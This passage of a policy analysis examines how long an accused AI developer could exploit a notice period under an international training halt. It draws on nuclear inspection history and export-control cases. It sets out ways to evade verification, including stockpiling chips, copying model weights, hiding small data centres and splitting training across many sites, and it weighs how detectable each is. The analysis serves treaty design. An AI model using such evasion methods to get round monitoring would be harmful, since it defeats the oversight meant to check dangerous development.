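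Ending the wait did not produce an answer either. By November 2025, the IAEA had inspected many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Then a new war began on 28 February 2026, less than two weeks after Grossi attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva (IAEA, 2026). Attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and the agency stopped all inspections in the country. In June, Grossi told the board that inspections had just resumed at a single site, the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026).

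The formal procedure moved even more slowly. After finding Iran in breach, the IAEA's board put off the next compulsory step for more than a year to give Iran further chances, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). In 1993 the board had referred North Korea to the Security Council at the same meeting where it found a breach. Iran kept its bombed sites closed during the delay, but North Korea had also kept its suspected sites closed after the quick referral.

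At the most recent board meeting, in November 2026, the same four governments complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, adds that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, and its wait for access, which was one day in June 2025, has now lasted seventeen months.

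### Traces that survived the clean-up

In an earlier case, delay did not protect Iran. In early 2003 the IAEA became interested in Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran said it had made centrifuge parts. Inspectors saw some of the buildings in March, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. By then workers had substantially altered the premises, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

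The five-month delay therefore failed to hide the activity. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had gone much further than it admitted. After about two more years of investigation, the agency concluded that most of this contamination had probably arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Without that investigation, governments could have misread what the particles showed about Iran's own work.

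The second case concerns a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in a speech to the United Nations on 27 September 2018 that Iran kept nuclear material there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran had not declared there. The IAEA later concluded that containers had left the warehouse in 2018, but it didn't know where they had gone.

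The speech can't have started the removal, since Netanyahu said in it that Iran was already emptying the building. A more likely trigger is his April announcement that Israeli agents had stolen Iran's nuclear archive. Iran could then guess which places Israel knew about. A government can give notice without meaning to by showing how good its intelligence is, and no treaty clause can regulate that.

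Inspectors who took samples at Turquzabad preserved evidence but did not secure the containers, and the board did not find a breach until more than six years later. Such traces help an accuser prove and punish a violation, but they don't help it stop the activity before it ends.

### A factory in Khartoum and a war in Iraq

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of nerve gas. The main physical evidence was one soil sample, taken near the factory, which the CIA said contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

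The United States gave Sudan no notice and never asked to inspect the plant. Afterwards Sudan asked for a United Nations investigation, which the American government opposed. A chemist working for the owner found no trace of the chemical in new samples. In 1999 the US Treasury released the owner's frozen assets after he sued. The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that senior officials still defended the strike, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

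The factory may still have been making ingredients for a weapon, but the strike made the truth much harder to establish. The missiles killed a watchman and destroyed a plant that made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Surprise had some value if al-Qaeda might soon have used such a weapon, because a warning would have given the owner time to ship the ingredients out. Officials relied on one soil sample when they weighed that risk against the risk of bombing an innocent factory. A few days' access to the site might have settled the question, or at least provided a second sample.

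In 2003 the accusers had much more information, but they invaded Iraq before UN inspectors had finished their work. The inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out several hundred inspections. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said the remaining work would take months. His teams were supervising the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

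The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Waiting some months for Blix's inspectors would have gained Iraq almost nothing, while the invasion started a war that killed well over 100,000 people.

Iraq had enough notice. It had been under suspicion for twelve years, and a Security Council resolution had offered it a last chance in November 2002. The failure was invading before inspectors had an answer. Iraq's own record made that easier. It had driven its magnets away from inspectors in 1991 and then destroyed weapons in secret without keeping good records, so its officials had little evidence to offer when they later told the truth. An innocent AI developer that deletes its training logs would also struggle to prove its innocence.

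### Nine months to look inside a tunnel

The suspicion about Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, ended better. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a large underground site there. Analysts feared it would house a new reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, in breach of the 1994 freeze. The United States demanded access, North Korea refused and asked for compensation, and the two governments bargained until 16 March 1999.

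American experts visited in May 1999, about nine months after the reports, and found a complex of bare, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that its size and layout made it unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit in May 2000 did not change that view.

North Korea had ample time to remove equipment, so empty tunnels alone would have been weak evidence. The shape of the rock was better evidence, because nobody could have changed it much without digging that satellites would have seen. Inspectors facing a delay should look for features the accused can't alter before the inspection. At a data centre, the closest equivalents are probably the power lines and the cooling plant, which show how much computing the building can support, but not what the chips were doing.

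Nine months was also tolerable because a reactor takes years to build and then has to run for a long time before its fuel holds enough plutonium for a bomb. The same delay would be three times as long as the 90-day training run in the invented case. The governments spent much of the nine months haggling over a price rather than checking facts. The agreement came with an American promise to support a potato-growing project and with new food aid, which American officials said was not a payment. The 1994 deal had not given the United States the right to inspect a suspected site on demand. If it had, and the host country had honoured that right, the experts could have measured the tunnels within days.

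## How much AI progress fits into a notice period

AI developers work much faster than nuclear reactor builders. During a notice period of 5, 30, 90 or 180 days, an accused developer might finish a training run it had already started, complete a new one, or continue its research.

### How much of the model is left to build

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Engineers then test the model for abilities and faults. Testing adds little capability, so a developer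 in a hurry can skip most of it.

Much of an AI model's improvement can come after pretraining. Two models from the American company OpenAI, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In an online comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a similar index for models from Anthropic, another American developer, as rising by about 29 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, the step from GPT-4o to o3 equals about nine months of Anthropic's current progress. OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart, but it had to develop the method in that time. A developer that already knows the method could presumably repeat the step faster.

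An accusation made at the end of pretraining may therefore come before a large part of the gain. Stopping work then is still valuable, but the accused developer already has a raw model that it can copy and train further later. An interim freeze would have to cover reinforcement learning too. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

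An accused developer may also lose little by stopping early. Two unreleased Anthropic models appear to be different saved versions of models the company released, and each scores within 1.7 points of its released counterpart. dprkay equates that difference with three weeks of progress.

There is little public evidence on how long training runs take. Outside estimates for the largest ones are usually three to four months, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another online comment. If an accuser is equally likely to send its notice at any point in a run, the chance that the developer finishes the run before the notice period ends is the length of the period divided by the length of the run.

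| Notice period | Chance that a 90-day run finishes | Chance that a 120-day run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6% | 4% |
| 30 days | 33% | 25% |
| 90 days | 100% | 75% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% |

The true chances are probably higher for the shorter periods, because evidence of a run builds up over time and analysts need time to interpret it. In the invented case, the notice went out on day 50 of 90, so 40 days of work remained.

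### What one data centre can compute

A developer could also start a new run after the notice arrives. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is one of the largest places to do this. Its output can be estimated in five steps.

1. Colossus 2 can supply its computing hardware with about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the growth of AI.
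2. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. It puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 of them in *AI data centers updates* (2026) and at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in *AI data centers* (2026). Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.16 million, each using roughly 820 watts.
3. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The whole site's peak is therefore about 1.16 × 10²¹.
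4. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Assume that the run achieves 40% of the peak, as in the invented case, or about 4.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second.
5. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the site can perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day if the developer devotes all of it to one run.

The largest training run in the Epoch data reproduced in *Power & grid demand* is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶. The table compares Colossus 2 and Horinger with the Grok 4 run, using the same 40% for both sites.

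| Period | Colossus 2, FLOP | Grok 4 runs | Horinger, FLOP | Grok 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| 180 days | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 14 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |

Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 12 days, while Horinger would need six months. The newest models are probably larger than Grok 4. If they take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as the long-run trend suggests, Colossus 2 could train one in 25 days.

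The treaty text by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit Colossus 2 would pass in 36 minutes. A notice period measured in days could not stop a developer from exceeding it, so monitors would have to detect the run when it starts. Exceeding the limit would not by itself be a catastrophe, since training dozens of existing models used more compute than that.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80% of the time. It also warns that a site may run many jobs at once, and using half the chips would double all the training times above. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve those times. Even at a third of the estimated speed, Colossus 2 could match the GPT-4.5 run in 30 days. The calculation leaves out the weeks that engineers may need to prepare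 data and fix faults, which would matter most to a developer starting from nothing in a five-day period.

A notice period of fixed length will also allow more computation every year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If construction continued at that rate during a halt, then seven months after signing the largest site could do in 15 days what took 30 days at the start. Two years after signing, it would need about three days.

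### How fast the models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress more directly than FLOP counts do, since FLOP reflect effort rather than ability. It gives models software tasks, records how long people need for the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the chance that a model succeeds. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The length at which models succeed 80% of the time is always much shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes it as more useful for deciding what to delegate without review.

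METR previously estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, a figure that IFP, an American think tank, still uses. In January 2026 METR revised its tests and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. After this revision, *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days. It forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

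| Period | Task length, doubling every seven months | Task length, growing tenfold a year | Gain on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | × 1.02 | × 1.03 | 0.4 points |
| 30 days | × 1.10 | × 1.21 | 2.4 points |
| 90 days | × 1.34 | × 1.76 | 7 points |
| 180 days | × 1.80 | × 3.1 | 14 points |

These figures are averages for a developer working normally, and they describe tasks with clear right answers. Five days of ordinary progress would be too little to notice. At the faster pace, 180 days would triple the length of the tasks a model can handle.

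METR staff also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

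The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

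If the pace of AI progress doubles, a developer can make as much progress in a 30-day notice period as it used to make in 60 days. Whether the pace keeps rising matters even more. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case, any fixed notice period would soon allow too much progress to be safe.

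nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same step arriving later. If so, it is a one-off change, and treaty drafters could allow for it by halving the notice period once. dprkay finds that a one-time jump from a larger line of models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old pace, also fits the data well.

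Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. According to IFP, Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October.

OpenAI's figures seem to show a much bigger change. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. By this measure, 30 days now bring as much progress as seven months did at the earlier rate.

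That comparison probably overstates what an accused developer could gain in a month. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, so the steep fall may partly reflect a backlog. Capability indexes also show no matching break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The same drop in loss therefore doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could also manipulate the measure if an agreement relied on it.

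An accuser would normally know even less about a rival's pace. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, and OpenAI chose to publish its data even though, as its chief scientist acknowledges, this gave competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A government that suspected a secret run in another country would have neither the developer's cooperation nor published data.

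### How much of a lead it uses up

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from one another.

Five days is about 2% of a seven-month lead, 30 days is 14%, 90 days is 42% and 180 days is 85%. A leader that stopped for one of these periods would lose that share of its lead only if the follower made the same progress as fast as the leader had. The follower may take longer, as in Gan's model, where a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. A Chinese developer with only one site like Horinger would also have far less compute than its American rivals, though it might have access to several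 sites.

If the accused developer already has a seven-month lead, it would extend that lead to about ten months during a 90-day notice period in which the accuser made no progress.

### Why six lost weeks may cost two or three days

Anthropic recently provided a real example of lost time when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down.

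The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the postponement would be four to six days, less than 20% of the delay.

This is plausible because Anthropic has delayed only one training run. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use what they learn. More chips may also be available by the time it starts.

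Other developers also keep working during a delay at one company, so the delay can't postpone the first dangerous model by more than that company's lead. If Anthropic were 20 days ahead of everyone else and lost 42 days, the model would arrive at most 20 days later. If Anthropic weren't in the lead, its delay might slow the field only by depriving others of ideas they would have learned from it.

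In the same kind of modelling, delaying research itself has a much larger effect. Amodei proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

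The estimate assumes that Anthropic will train its model later and that its rivals keep going in the meantime, so it can't simply be reversed to conclude that an accused developer that gains six weeks advances by only two or three days. Under a halt, a run that the accuser stops may never finish, and the rivals have stopped too. Six extra weeks could therefore give the accused a complete model that nobody else is allowed to build, or perhaps only a partly trained one if the run still had ten weeks to go.

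The reversal is partly right in two situations. If the halt restricts large training runs but allows research, the notice period adds only the training, because the accused would have made its research progress anyway. If the accused is seven months behind the leader, an extra month's work narrows the gap but doesn't by itself produce anything more capable than the leader's existing model.

### Gains that a rival can't reverse

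A rival can match most progress on benchmarks. If the accused gained 2.4 points in 30 days, an accuser released from the halt could gain the same amount in about a month once its own programme was running at that pace again. The loss becomes permanent only if the accused uses its advantage before then, or if the new model is itself dangerous.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an accused developer had trained models like these during a notice period, it would have made a real gain without causing an irreversible disaster.

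A few weeks might be enough to exploit a more capable model, and an accuser that needed months to restart its own training would then respond too late. IFP describes two relevant risks. A new ability could favour attackers, for instance in biology, before anyone could build defences. Or a developer could keep a model far ahead of any public one for its own use, to gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations.

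Automated research could also make the advantage grow. Once a model can do nearly all the work of improving AI, the accused could use it to build a better one during the rest of the notice period, while the accuser made no progress. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, whereas METR's simple forecast is that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. IFP cautions that automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, because developers could run short of data or because gains on checkable problems might not carry over to messier work.

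The averages in the tables above don't show the worst case, in which a training run finishes during the notice period. Five days of ordinary work adds about 0.4 points to Anthropic's index, which a rival could ignore. But if training runs last three to four months and notices arrive at random points in them, about one run in twenty will finish within those five days, and the resulting model could be dangerous.

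## Whether chips and models can be stockpiled, moved or hidden in time

An accused developer that can't finish its training run during the notice period may try to move or hide its models and chips instead. No developer has done this under an AI treaty. The closest evidence comes from export controls, because governments have several times announced a restriction on chips, or given buyers reason to expect one, months before it took effect.

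### Buying before the deadline

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced that any chipmaker using American technology would need a licence to make chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone company. Huawei relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for its best chips. TSMC had 120 days to finish and ship its existing Huawei orders.

Huawei couldn't add to those orders after the announcement, because TSMC stopped accepting new ones that day, Frumusanu reports in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (2020). But Huawei may have seen the rule coming, since it had placed a $700 million order just before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period*. TSMC then couldn't make all the chips in time. Leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* suggest that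 Huawei ordered as many as 15 million of its newest phone chips and received about 8.8 million, or 59%.

Huawei gained more from its earlier preparations. TSMC began raising its output of Huawei's base-station chips in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the cutoff, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Arise News. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Huawei had already stockpiled three to twelve months' worth of chips in 2018.

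Part of this was ordinary growth, since Chinese carriers were spending $170 billion on 5G networks and would have needed many base-station chips anyway. The phone chips look much more like a stockpile. Fortune (2021) reports that Huawei's consumer sales grew by only 3.3% in 2020, after 45.1% the year before, while its rush to buy chips cut the group's cash flow by 61.5% to $5.4 billion. Market watchers quoted in The Standard's *Huawei launches chip hunt as TSMC pulls plug* expected the stock to last only until early 2021.

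The United States also tightened the rule before the 120 days were over. In August it extended the licence requirement to any chip from a foreign maker that relied on American technology, as Chan explains in *‘A real uphill battle’* (2020). That closed off the obvious alternative of buying chips designed by other companies.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, had a similar deadline in 2023. In March the Dutch government said it would require export licences for some of these machines, and ASML could keep shipping most of the affected models to China until the end of the year. China had accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022. In 2023 its share was 8% in the first quarter, 24% in the second, 46% in the third and 39% in the fourth.

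ASML said that most of the machines filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could deliver because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. China's share then rose to 49% in early 2024, after the licence requirement took effect, because Chinese factories were also buying older machines that the rule didn't cover. The deadline probably sped up some deliveries, but the sales figures can't show how many.

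Nvidia's Chinese customers had less warning. By August 2023 they had ordered about $5 billion of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but only $1 billion worth was due for delivery that year. On 17 October the US government announced a ban on these chips that would take effect in 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the ban applied immediately.

Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, perhaps a fifth of what China had acquired legally or made itself by the end of that year. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, but Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of them in the quarter when the restriction began.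 The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January had made many companies want more chips, so fear of a ban doesn't explain all of these orders.

In each case factory output limited how much buyers could get, and the buyers who did best had ordered long before the official notice. A developer accused of breaching a halt would find it even harder to buy chips in time, because the agreement would already track new chips. Stockpiling is a bigger problem while governments are still negotiating a halt, or after a member announces that it will withdraw. Refusing new orders from the day of the announcement, as TSMC did, would help in both situations.

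### Copying a model

A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send a trillion-weight model, which takes up about two terabytes, in 27 minutes. No plausible notice period is short enough to prevent this. Abolishing notice wouldn't prevent it either, because developers routinely save backups during training and may have stored some elsewhere before anyone accused them. They can copy an unfinished model the same way, although the data needed to resume its training makes the file several times larger.

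A permanent limit on the speed of a data centre's connections can slow the copying of model weights. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China move their chips into jointly monitored data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the connections out of these buildings would be so slow that sending the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives.

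Limiting a site's outgoing data so strictly that two terabytes would take 20 years to leave conflicts with selling AI services. The site's traffic could average no more than about 25 kilobits, or roughly 500 words, a second. A site that sent its customers a million words a second would send two terabytes in four days. Monitors would therefore have to check that the outgoing data consists of answers to customers, as well as measure how much there is.

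A stolen or hidden copy also needs chips to run on. A two-terabyte copy fills the memory of 25 H100s, far fewer than the thousands of chips that trained it. A developer that wanted to run many copies at once, for instance to automate its research, would need a large hidden site.

### Moving the chips

Chips take much longer to move than model weights, mostly because of what they need at their destination. The 20,000 chips in the invented case would fill about 2,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 325 tonnes in total. A few dozen trucks could take them away within days.

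Removing the chips also stops the training run. To restart it, the developer needs a building with enough power, cooling and fast cabling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power needed at about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, so this cluster would need 20 megawatts. The fastest large build that Finke found took about four months, so a developer that began looking for a new site on the day of the accusation would still have its chips in storage when a 30-day or 90-day notice period ended. A developer that already had an empty building with power and cooling could probably restart within weeks.

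Idle chips may still be worth hiding, because the developer could use them after the dispute. But if inspectors had already counted the chips, they would know how many were missing, and the removal would itself be evidence, as with Iraq's convoy in 1991. Hiding chips is more likely to work for a developer whose chips nobody has ever counted.

### Finding a hidden site

How easily others can find a hidden site depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes.

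| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres in the world at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling is conspicuous for a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times as large have a cooling tower. The smallest fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its electricity use looks like that of any one of millions of ordinary businesses.

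The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection is tentative because it comes from a single program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

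Even the smallest site in this range could pass the training limit in the treaty text by Scher and colleagues in about a day, and inspectors' work will get harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold about four times as much computing power in three years as it does now.

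Evidence can come from permit documents as well as satellites. Tom's Hardware reports that permit documents for 39 planned data centres in western China named the restricted Nvidia chips the companies meant to use, and that the plans added up to more than 14,000 servers. Commercial builders leave such traces because they need permits, customers and investors. A military project needs none of these, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

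For such projects, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests methods that don't depend on a site's size, such as whistleblower programmes and a continuous record of who holds each chip. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. According to the paper, a government that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, along with the hundreds of megawatts needed to run many such clusters. A government without a secret supply of chips when it was accused would have to take them from sites that others were watching.

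### Training across many small sites

A developer might try to avoid using one conspicuous building by splitting its training run among many small ones, but communication between them is an obstacle. Usually, each group of chips processes a different part of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups must then combine these changes before continuing, or each would be training a different model.

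For a trillion-weight model, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes. Chips in the same building can exchange it in seconds over many fast links. At 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, each exchange takes nearly 11 minutes. If the run needed 100,000 such exchanges, they alone would take two years.

Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange less data, less often. But the longer the sites work separately, the more their versions of the model differ, and merging them loses some of what each has learned. The developer needs more computation to reach the same result. It also has to keep many sites running at once and cope with the failures of the slowest ones.

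Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty text with this method in mind. The text limits unregistered clusters to 16 H100s, and it counts chips as one cluster if links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together over a network. In theory this already covers distributed training, but a developer could keep thousands of unregistered clusters below the limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it belonged to anything larger.

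The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since simulated such networks. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit on unregistered clusters, capping their memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites, because each site could hold fewer chips. The developer would need tens of thousands of them.

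MIRI expects other countries to discover a network this large in three main ways:

- When the agreement begins, governments would locate most existing chips, leaving few for a secret network.
- Technicians would have to visit every site to set it up and maintain it, and any of them could report it in return for protection.
- Inspectors who examined one suspicious site might find traces of its connection to the others.

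The second seems especially strong. If each of 20,000 sites had a one in 10,000 chance of being reported in a given month, the chance of at least one report would be 86%. (These odds are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sites are independent.) A report about one site wouldn't necessarily expose the rest, but it would give inspectors somewhere to start.

MIRI concludes that an operation like this would be highly unlikely to stay secret, but that conclusion depends heavily on the number of sites. A government already prepared to break the treaty could also ignore the registration limit and hide 20 clusters of 5,000 chips, which together would have as much computing power as one site of 100,000. With so few sites, far fewer people would know about the operation. MIRI's simulator also extrapolates from published experiments to untried scales, so better methods could bring costs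 below its predictions.

A developer can't set up tens of thousands of sites, or even 20 large ones, after it receives an accusation, so it would have to build and test the network beforehand. Once the network is running, the developer can continue its run during a notice period of any length, just as it could in a single building.

### What smuggling shows

AI chips are already being acquired secretly on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

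Epoch used two methods to estimate this figure. It first added up the chips in public allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how many each one sells, which gave 700,000.

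The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged chips. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. It is unclear where the rest went.

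Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40,000 a month. If smuggling continued at that rate, an accused developer in China could in principle receive 80,000 during the 60-day wait in the invented case. That would be enough for a serious training run if the developer got all of them and had the data center capacity to run them.

But smugglers needed time to reach that rate, and the volume grew as they set up front companies and found suppliers. Such arrangements can take a long time. In a separate case in 2024, TSMC cut off a customer suspected of passing its chips to Huawei, and Taiwan's economics ministry said the customer was an old client that had been buying since before the 2020 deadline, according to Fortune (2024). An accused developer could use an existing channel during a notice period, but it couldn't create one on this scale.

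Smuggling chips into China is also easier than hiding them under a treaty would be. Reselling the chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise them online and buyers can install them in ordinary data centres. If the Chinese government joined a halt in good faith, it could close this market. It could instead cheat by protecting the smugglers, but it would then have to hide the chips from foreign inspectors.

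### How much a government could hide

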